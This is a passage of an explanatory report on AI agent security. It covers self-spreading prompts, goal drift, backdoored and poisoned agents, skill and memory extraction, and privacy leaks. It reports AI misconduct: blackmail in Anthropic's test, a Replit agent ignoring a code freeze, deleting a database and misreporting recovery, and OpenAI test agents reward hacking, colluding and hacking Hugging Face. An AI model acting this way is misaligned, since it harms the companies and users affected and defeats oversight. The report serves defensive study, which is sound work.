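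If the agents share a memory or a retrieval store, the false rule can spread without any messages between them. The compliance agent writes the rule there once, and the others find it when they search for foundations. Unlike a message, the shared record is available to every agent that searches the store, including one that the bank installs next year.

All 18 multi-agent attacks in *Agents of Chaos* spread from agent to agent, partly because the review counts an attack as multi-agent only if interaction between agents is central to it. There is less experimental evidence on multi-agent systems than on single agents. Baek and colleagues found that most of the studies they selected tested agents working alone, with less coverage of complex groups and of threats that persist over a long time.

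Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues cite two experiments on how attacks spread between agents, one through shared memory and one through messages. In the second, *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari built a self-propagating prompt, which tells each agent to copy the prompt into its output. The next agent reads that output, follows the prompt and passes it on. The prompt can also give agents different jobs, so that one collects private data and another, which has the right tool, sends it out. In a simulated community of agents that talked in pairs, the number of infected agents grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few uninfected agents remained.

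### When an outbreak grows

Whether such a prompt spreads or dies out depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. If an agent sends n messages while it is infected, each to a different clean agent, and each message infects its recipient with probability p, the average number of new infections is

R = n × p

If an infected agent sends five messages, each with a 0.3 chance of transmission, it infects an average of R = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others. Those infect 2.25 more on average, and the tenth round adds about 58. By then, about 170 agents have caught the prompt, counting the first. If the chance of transmission were 0.1, R would be 0.5, and the outbreak would infect two agents on average, counting the first.

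An outbreak tends to grow when R is above 1, though chance can still end it early. With these numbers, the first agent infects nobody with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chain eventually dies out about 32% of the time. In a limited population, growth slows as messages reach agents that are already infected. When fewer than two-thirds of the agents are clean, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), and the number of new infections starts to fall.

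Memory affects n because an agent that forgets the prompt at the end of a task can pass it on only during that task. Suppose instead that the agent remembers the prompt and sends one message a day. If the bank clears the agent's memory after five days, R is 1.5. If it does so after three, R is 0.9 and the outbreak should fade. The bank only needs to keep R below 1, which doesn't require blocking every message or making its models immune.

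In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated a much larger population of up to one million agents, each running a small open model that handles images as well as text. They put one altered image into the memory of a single agent. In each round the agents talked in pairs, and one agent in each pair chose an image from its memory and sent it to the other, which saved it. The alteration made the agents likely to choose that image and to produce harmful text when they saw it. After roughly thirty rounds, almost all the agents had the image in memory.

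The simulation favoured the attacker. Every agent used the same model, so an image tuned to fool one could fool them all, and random pairing let it reach every part of the population. A bank's agents, by contrast, talk mostly to a few fixed partners and may run on models from different suppliers. Leong also had some OpenAI models write to a shared memory and others read from it, but says the experiment does not demonstrate transfer between models. The transmission probability p in a real mixture of agents is therefore unknown, and the 0.3 used above is only an illustration.

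## What changes when the system pursues a goal over time?

Poisoned memories and self-copying prompts start with an attacker. An agent that works on one job for weeks can also go wrong without one, because it keeps choosing new steps and nobody checks most of them.

### Hijacking, drift and harmful means

Suppose the compliance officer tells the bank's agent to make sure that every category A customer re-verifies properly within the 90 days.

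In goal hijacking, an attacker replaces or alters the agent's goal, usually through indirect prompt injection. The fraudster might plant a notice on the regulator's page saying that the exercise now aims to register all family foundations with his "verification office". The agent would then work out which foundations to contact and which documents to send him. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists goal hijacking first and gives EchoLeak as an example. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. *Agents of Chaos* has a narrower category for attacks that manipulate the choice of goal, the state of the task or the planning logic, and counts ordinary injected instructions separately. EchoLeak's email ordered one particular leak without changing the employee's question, so it would probably count as an ordinary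 injection there.

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, whether or not an attacker causes it. For example, branch managers might write to a bank's agent every day about customers who dislike its identity checks. Even if none of them asks for lower standards, by the sixth week the agent might accept blurred passport scans that it would have rejected in the first week.

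An agent can also choose harmful means to a goal that nobody has changed. Near the deadline, some customers still haven't replied, so the agent blocks their cards, because people with blocked cards contact their bank quickly. The officer never ruled this out because it hadn't occurred to her. Suppose the agent compares plans only by the share of customers who re-verify in time, and expects 90% from reminders and 98% from blocking cards. It will block the cards. If the officer would subtract a cost h for the harm to customers, she prefers reminders whenever

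0.98 − h < 0.90

or whenever h is above 0.08. The agent has the right goal but lacks the term h.

The three failures leave different evidence. After a hijacking, an investigator can look for the planted text. Drift may be visible only when the investigator compares early decisions with late ones, because each step differs little from the one before. An agent can block the cards in a single step, and every record of its goal will look correct.

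### Drift in a simulated investment firm

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having four models manage a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so an agent could not serve both with the same money. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and traded through simulated tools.

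For 30 quarters, the researchers put pressure on the agent to pursue the other goal. It read news of successful rivals and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, but no message directly told it to change its goal. The researchers then compared φ_e, the share of the available budget that it put into the right stocks under pressure, with φ_b, the same share in a run without pressure:

GD = φ_b − φ_e

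Negative scores are set to zero, and the maximum is 1. An agent that put 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction, much as a human fund manager might consider her investors' complaints without disobeying her instructions.

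In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards lowering emissions, and then switch back. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few it should have sold. The other models also kept wrong stocks more often than they bought new ones. If the bank's agent behaved similarly after a temporary loosening of its rules, it might check new customers strictly again but leave the earlier weak approvals in place.

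Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted only because the original instruction was far back in the text. They replaced the first phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They also note that real agents seldom face such a stark choice of goals or such constant pressure.

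### Inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with seven newer versions of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. They scored the whole portfolio in each quarter:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_right − B_wrong) / B_total

The score depends on how much the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal and how much it invests in stocks that suit the competing goal. It is 0 if all the money is in the first group and 1 if it is all in the second, and an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to 0. All seven newer versions stayed at essentially 0 under pressure for 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

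The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model take over for the next ten, with the earlier record in its prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which write out intermediate steps before acting, usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version with a temporary goal. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held.

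How often a model followed its system prompt over a user message that openly contradicted it did not predict these results well. Qwen3-235B did so more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user but resisted drift better in several other tests. Preliminary experiments with an agent that ranked emergency room patients suggest that drift inheritance also depends heavily on the setting.

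If these results carry over to a bank, replacing the agent's model mid-job may not restore its standards. The new model's record will contain six weeks of approved blurred scans, and it may follow that precedent. Starting it with the original instructions and a clean record would be safer, although it would then need another source for any useful information in the old record.

Thirty quarters is still short compared with the work companies now give to agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business through more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of failures from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear connection to how full the model's context was. An average over many runs would therefore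 understate how badly the worst run can go.

The survey also describes how the software can cause drift. Many agents condense the record of a task when it becomes too long, and this can silently erase part of it. If the lost part is the officer's order not to approve any foundation without her signature, the rule is no longer in the text the agent works from. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) treats drift as a known failure and trains a second agent to steer the first one back to its goal.

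An agent that never drifts from its goal isn't necessarily safe. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive models currently pose less risk because they can't hold a goal for long, and that a more persistent agent may also be harder to correct.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would choose harmful means to protect a harmless goal. It gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

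The scenario was contrived, in that it placed the threat and the secret close together and left the agent few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. It also said that nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and that Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was in a test. The second figure also makes good results from newer models harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

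A later Anthropic experiment examined how such behaviour might arise. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an October 2026 *Fortune* article, reports that Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and rewarded it for using them. The model then broke rules more readily in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers.

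### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application on Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a code freeze, which barred changes to the software, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. According to SFist (2025), his screenshots show the agent writing that it had ignored these instructions and "panicked".

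The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either invented this answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

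Masad's confirmation is good evidence that the deletion happened, but the agent's explanation is much weaker evidence of why. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account, and people who delete databases often say they panicked. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes the agent as having "reportedly" executed the destructive commands. It is unclear whether the agent had lost track of the freeze during a long session, which would be closer to drift, or still had the instruction in its prompt and chose a forbidden step anyway, which would be closer to harmful means.

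### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a practice target, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products so that it could measure the agents' full ability.

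METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to leave messages for each other, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

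The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one server, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

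OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test but decided there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

### What were the agents trying to do?

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators traced the attack to the test. Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score instead of giving up. Researchers call getting a high score by a method the developers did not intend "reward hacking".

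OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was trying to look up solutions. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out the secret answer that was supposed to prove success, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI agrees that most agents already had the answer and that many kept attacking because of their beliefs about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

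The August investigations indicate that at least some of the agents knew they were doing something wrong, although early reports had suggested otherwise. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee said in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. But in reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described using a leaked credential against an outside company as "arguably unauthorized". METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they expected it to help other agents cheat too. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

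The scoring may have encouraged this. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors noticed that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1, a failure is worth 0 and cheating goes undetected with probability q, then an honest admission scores 0 and cheating scores q on average. Cheating can never do worse. With a penalty c for getting caught, cheating pays only if

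q − (1 − q)c > 0, or q > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 4, for instance, an agent would need a better than 80% chance of escaping detection to gain from cheating on average. Unlike grades on a test, grades during training change a model's weights. OpenAI found that similar cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it.

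The agents at first used harmful means to pursue their original goal, but some of their goals later changed too. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. One agent noted that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the "swarm". When another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This resembles goal hijacking, except that the hijacker was another agent in the same test.

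METR's conclusions about the agents' motives come mainly from about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They warn that the model often took the agents' own descriptions at face value. They also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their records, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer. The figures for what the agents reached are more reliable because Hugging Face could check its own systems.

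### Is harm without an attacker a security threat?

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers attacks and leaves out failures without an adversary. *Agents of Chaos* likewise excludes ordinary model errors. OWASP's list, however, includes failures without an adversary. Its tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit deletion as the example.

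Accidents are worth separating from security threats because an attacker looks for the conditions in which a system fails and then creates them. Suppose a rare phrase makes the bank's agent block a customer's card by mistake, and the phrase appears in one task in 10,000. At 1,000 tasks a month, the bank should expect about one wrongly blocked card every ten months and may decide to accept that. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in a hundred emails the same afternoon. The bank can estimate the rate of accidents from past experience, but that rate is little help in judging the risk of an attack. If every harmful mistake counted as a security threat, the term would also cover nearly all software faults.

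One reason to treat agents that act harmfully on their own as security threats is that they can violate the confidentiality and integrity of a victim's systems even if nobody intended it. Hugging Face lost credentials and private code, and it had to shut out the agents just as it would have had to shut out human intruders. More importantly, the agents behaved like attackers. They searched for weaknesses, shared what they found and tried something else when a method failed. Past accident rates are a poor guide to such behaviour, as they are to a burglar's, because it adapts to obstacles. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) as of security.

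The two positions conflict less if the test is whether the agent works around the controls meant to stop it. The agents in the Hugging Face case did so for days, which makes them a security threat by any practical standard, even though no person directed them. The bank's agent is not working around a control when it blocks cards, because it uses a permission the bank gave it. The Replit deletion looks more like the bank case. The agent ignored an instruction, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it had to defeat a technical barrier, and its false statement about recovery may have been a mistake. "Rogue" is a strong word for that, though the fixes Replit chose, such as separating the databases, would also have limited an attacker.

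A court may soon consider who is responsible for such an agent. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had created a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. California is seeking penalties from OpenAI on the theory that the company should have contained the agents it ran.

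## What becomes of poisoning, extraction and leakage inside an agent?

An agent contains a trained model, so attackers can still poison the model's training data, copy the model, extract what it has memorised or give it inputs that cause errors. These attacks can do more damage in an agent than in a static model. Inside an agent, a poisoned model can run a command as well as give a wrong answer, and an attacker who wants private records can look for them in the agent's memory and accounts as well as in the model's weights.

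### Backdoors that trigger an action

A backdoor's trigger changes a label or a passage of text in a static model, but in an agent it can produce a tool call. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in programming agents, explains that the agent's software runs a correctly formatted call from a backdoored model exactly as it would run a harmless one. If the bank's agent had a backdoor triggered by family foundations, it could send a foundation's file to the fraudster and then continue the identity check.

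*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes BadAgent, an early study in which triggers made agents download malicious software or buy a product of the attacker's choice. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, but in the main experiments the researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which few real attackers could do.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, needed far less poison. Developers often train agents on traces, which record what an agent observed (o) and what it did (a) at each step:

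(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 4,000 traces of customer service for a simulated shop. In the poisoned traces, they put a trigger into an ordinary tool call and followed it with another call that sent the user's details to an outside server. The attack success rate rose very steeply with the number of poisoned traces:

| Poisoned traces | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
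|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |

An attacker can poison an agent's training data without access to it. To save money, many developers have a strong "teacher" agent work through websites and tools, then train a smaller "student" agent on its traces. If the teacher follows instructions planted in a page, the student learns to follow them too, so a single successful prompt injection can create a lasting weakness in the student.

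Boisvert and colleagues tested this with a compromised tool in the shop and with altered web pages. When 5% of the shop traces were poisoned, the student leaked data in every task where it met the planted text again. On the web, poisoning 2.3% of the traces gave a success rate of about 92%. The same text worked on students that had never trained on poisoned traces in only 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks.

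A developer might be pleased with the poisoned student, because its success rate on ordinary shop tasks was 43.8%, compared with 22.6% before training. Further training may not expose the backdoor either. After three more rounds of practice on clean tasks, a poisoned shop agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this practice, so the training had no bad behaviour to correct. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked the details, completed the task and still earned the full reward.

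A backdoor is easier to notice when it interferes with the user's task. In another test, the trigger sent a web agent to the attacker's site. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

The attacker can also change what a backdoor does after the model is deployed. In experiments by Hu and colleagues on poisoned pretraining data, the trigger made the agent download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. The link between trigger and address is fixed in the weights, but the attacker can replace the program at that address at any time. With a static model, the attacker would have to choose the false answer before training.

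An agent's history can also act as a trigger. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) tested such backdoors in robots controlled by language models, with ten trials for each combination of robot, model and map. The robots carried out the malicious command in all ten trials for every combination except one, where they did so in nine. Without the trigger, they still completed most of their ordinary tasks, so a short acceptance test would probably have missed the backdoor.

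Malicious agent skills require no training, and *Agents of Chaos* notes that attackers can make the harmful behaviour appear only in certain contexts. Installing such a skill is much like introducing a backdoor, though deleting the skill removes it.

### Stealing the instructions around the model

The weights are only part of what makes an agent valuable. Its owner may have spent months on the system prompt, the tool definitions and the skills. *SEEK* (2026), which studies attacks on scientific agents, describes how researchers first extracted system prompts, then private document collections, then records in agents' memories, and most recently skills.

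Suppose the bank's agent has a skill for checking family foundations, which lists the documents to request, the warning signs and the cases to refer to a human. A rival bank could use a copy instead of writing its own, and a money launderer could use one to learn which warning signs to avoid.

*Daydreaming* (2026) compares skill stealing with model extraction and notes that a skill is added to a general model without changing its weights. A thief can therefore install a stolen skill on another agent and use it immediately, without the training that distillation requires.

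*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) measured the threat on commercial agents that outsiders could only query. The researchers often recovered a hidden skill, or reconstructed its meaning, within a few attempts. Filtering the questions and answers reduced the leakage but did not stop it. The study mainly targeted a single skill, so its results don't show how often attackers would succeed against skills in general.

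An agent that refuses to reveal its instructions may still reveal them through its actions. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) studies how an attacker can infer a skill from the steps an agent visibly takes on a set of test tasks. If the bank's agent asks every foundation for a list of beneficiaries and refers any with more than ten beneficiaries to a human, a few applicants can work out the rule by comparing their experiences. Even if the bank hid the agent's intermediate steps, applicants would still see the questions the agent has to ask.

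A system prompt becomes harder to extract as it becomes more complicated. According to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), earlier attacks treated the prompt as simple text, but an agent's prompt can resemble a program, with branching logic and formal tool descriptions. An existing attack did worse as prompts became longer and more structured, and when the attacker could see only part of the output.

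The attacker may also be unsure whether the extracted text is real. *Just Ask* (2026) assessed extracted system prompts partly by checking whether repeated attempts gave the same result. Agreement is useful evidence, but a model could invent the same plausible prompt several times. Even a genuine skill may be of limited use to the attacker. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) found that a weaker agent cannot always carry out the procedures in a stolen skill, though this is less of a problem for an attacker with access to a strong commercial model.

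### Reading an agent's memory

A static model can reveal a training record only if its weights retain some trace of it, but an agent's memory may contain a record word for word, even if no model trained on it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) used an attack called MEXTRA to test whether an ordinary user could extract such records.

The targets were a health-records agent and a shopping agent, both based on GPT-4o. Each stored 200 past questions and their solutions in memory. For every new request, the agent retrieved the k most similar records as examples. The attacker asked for these examples instead of help with a task, and specified a form the agent could produce. The shopping agent, for instance, could only search and click, so it had to put the records into the site's search box.

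If an agent retrieves k records per request, n requests can expose at most n × k records. Thirty requests to the health agent, which retrieved four records at a time, could have exposed 120. They exposed 50 different past questions, a quarter of the memory. Thirty requests to the shopping agent, which retrieved three at a time, exposed 26 of a possible 90.

The main obstacle was that similar requests retrieved similar records. Most of the requests worked, but the 30 sent to the health agent retrieved only 55 different records. An attacker who knows how the agent measures similarity can vary their requests to reach more of the memory. With 50 requests to the shopping agent, this raised the number of different records retrieved from 35 to 84, although the agent did not reveal all of them.

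Hayes and colleagues found training texts far harder to extract. The two studies used different models and data, but the gap is plausible because a memory system is designed to find stored text and add it to the model's input.

MEXTRA worked only because all users shared one memory. If the bank gives each customer a separate memory, a customer who sends such requests can retrieve only his own records. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Isolated but Exposed* that a malicious tool can get around this separation. When a patient asks an agent to book a medical appointment, the agent may add details of his illness from memory to the request it sends to the booking service. The service then receives private information without having access to the memory.

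A malicious service can exploit this further because its replies influence what the agent retrieves next. In the attack by Gao and colleagues, the tool's first reply contains an instruction to keep sending retrieved memories back to the tool. Later replies contain only search terms, on different subjects chosen to reach memories the attacker hasn't seen. If every reply repeated the instruction, the instruction's wording would affect the similarity search and keep bringing up the same records.

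Gao and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with 200 private records in memory. With GPT-5-mini, the attack extracted 80% of the records, compared with 30% for the best earlier method they adapted. This assumed that users called the tool 200 times. In a more realistic test with only 20 calls, the attacker still got 47% by also leaving an instruction that restarted the attack later. Users might notice something wrong, since the agent answered their questions correctly only 61.5% of the time in the 80% test.

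### Telling more than the task needs

An agent can also expose private data when nobody is trying to steal it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed software change after reading a chat between colleagues. The chat also mentioned that one of them would soon be absent, and the agent included this in its comment.

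Agents based on three versions of GPT-4 leaked irrelevant private information in 25% to 46% of tasks. The rate was about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% for text-based agents that used Llama models. Leaks were more common in tasks that involved more writing. At least one of the agents leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that required a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that required adding a product to a wish list.

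A static model could make the same mistake in a draft, but an agent may have access to far more private material than a user would paste into a chat.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also argue that asking a model whether it should share something overstates how careful it is in practice. However, the "in practice" scores in that comparison are identical to the task-success scores elsewhere in the paper. If the paper's privacy scores are used instead, the argument holds for GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% when asked and 63.8% when acting, but not for Llama 3.3, which scored 81.7% when asked and 88.2% when acting.

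Newer models have not solved the problem. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests. They asked whether each piece of information was appropriate for the person receiving it, since a detail that suits a family group may not suit a colleague. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios:

| Model | Included everything required | Leaked something inappropriate |
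|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore among the most helpful agents, but it also leaked information most often. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to find scenarios in which other models completed the task and leaked information. The results are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often an agent will leak information. In another recent test, *AgentPrivArena* (2026), leak rates ranged from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

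A website operator can exploit this habit without planting instructions for the agent. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies web forms that ask for something the user has not provided. The attack depends on the requested item being missing from the sources the user has authorised for the task but present in more sensitive sources that the agent can also reach.

Suppose the officer asks the bank's agent to register a foundation with an outside verification service and gives the agent the foundation's name and address. The form also requires the director's date of birth. A careful employee might stop and ask, but the agent may open the director's file, which puts his passport number and family contacts into the model's prompt along with the date. If the form includes a note that extra contact details will speed up the process, the agent may submit those too.

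Cheong and colleagues tested this with three agent programs and models from three companies. By their measure, unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. Supplying the missing item cut disclosure by more than half overall, but the effect varied by task. In a travel booking, several models disclosed more when they had everything they needed, apparently because they focused more on the optional fields. In a job application, three models invented an email address instead of looking for the real one, which protected the applicant's privacy but made the application useless.

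### Images that steer an agent

Many agents operate a computer by taking screenshots, which the model uses to decide where to click and what to type. Any picture on the screen therefore becomes part of the model's input. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes how an attacker can subtly alter an image and place it in a social media post or a desktop background, where the agent will capture it in a screenshot.

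With a static image classifier, the attacker may be satisfied with any wrong label. With an agent, he usually wants a particular action, a*. If s stands for the developer's instructions, u for the user's request and d for the screenshot, he looks for a change δ that makes this action as likely as possible:

minimise L(f_θ(s, u, d + δ), a*), with δ = 0 outside the attacker's image

L is the loss when a* counts as the correct output. The attacker doesn't know what the user will request or what else will be on the screen, so the same δ has to work in many situations. The model must also write the action in a form the software accepts, and one wrong character can make a command fail.

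In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested altered images on web pages they controlled, using five publicly available agents or models. The complete attack succeeded in 20.3% of 600 cases. In some cases, the agent ran the malicious command and then finished the user's task, so the user would have seen the expected result and had little reason to look further.

The following table compares the older threats in the two kinds of system:

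| Threat | Target in a static model | Target in an agent | Timing in a static model | Timing in an agent | Worst outcome in a static model | Worst outcome in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Answers | Tool calls as well as answers | Planted before training ends; works when a query contains the trigger | Can also enter while a teacher agent collects traces; works when the trigger appears in a request, page, tool result or the agent's history | Many people rely on a false answer | The attacker's program runs on users' computers |
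| Model extraction | Weights or abilities | Also system prompts, tool definitions and skills | After release, usually over many queries | After release, sometimes within a few queries | A rival gets a copy of the model | A rival gets the agent's working methods, or a criminal learns how to avoid its checks |
| Exposure of private data | Training records | Also memory, files and connected accounts | After training, and only for data collected before it | During any task, including for data received that day | A memorised record appears in an answer | An outsider receives most of a user's stored records |
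| Adversarial examples | The answer to one input | The next action | When the model processes the altered input | When the altered image appears on the screen | A person or machine acts on a wrong answer | A malicious command runs while the user's task appears to go normally |

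## What do tests and recorded incidents show?

An attack success rate of 5% measures different things for an image classifier and a bank's AI agent. Recorded incidents are also hard to compare, because some attacks are much easier to notice than others.

### One rate, several meanings

Suppose a researcher alters 1,000 photographs of road signs and a classifier mislabels 50 of them. The attack success rate is 5%. The researcher knows the correct label for each photograph. The classifier normally gives the same answer for the same photograph, so resubmitting the other 950 would gain her nothing.

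Testing an agent involves more choices than testing a static model. The tester has to pick a task, a place to plant the attacker's instruction, such as a comment, and an outcome that counts as success, such as an email reaching the attacker's address. An LLM's output is usually partly random, so the agent may ignore a planted comment in one run and follow the same comment in the next. The tester also has to decide whether one attempt means one planted comment, one task in which the agent reads ten comments, or one attacker who gets a hundred tries.

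A long task gives the attacker more chances, because the agent reads more pages, emails and tool results. But an attack that takes several steps fails if any step fails. Suppose a fraudster needs a bank's agent to find passport scans, attach them and send them. If each step works 80% of the time once the previous one has worked, the theft succeeds in 0.8³, or about 51%, of attempts. A researcher who counted success as soon as the agent found the scans would report 80%.

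Tests of other attacks on static models use different measures. Souly and colleagues counted poisoned documents, and Carlini and colleagues counted the dollars they spent recovering a layer of a commercial model. Nobody can convert 250 poisoned documents into an injection rate, so these tests show that each attack works but not which is the greater danger.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, succeeds at least once with probability

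1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance down to 1%, a bank would need an agent that falls for only about one attempt in 10,000.

The formula fails when the attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by Gray Swan, a company that measures AI security, which used very strong attacks:

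| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

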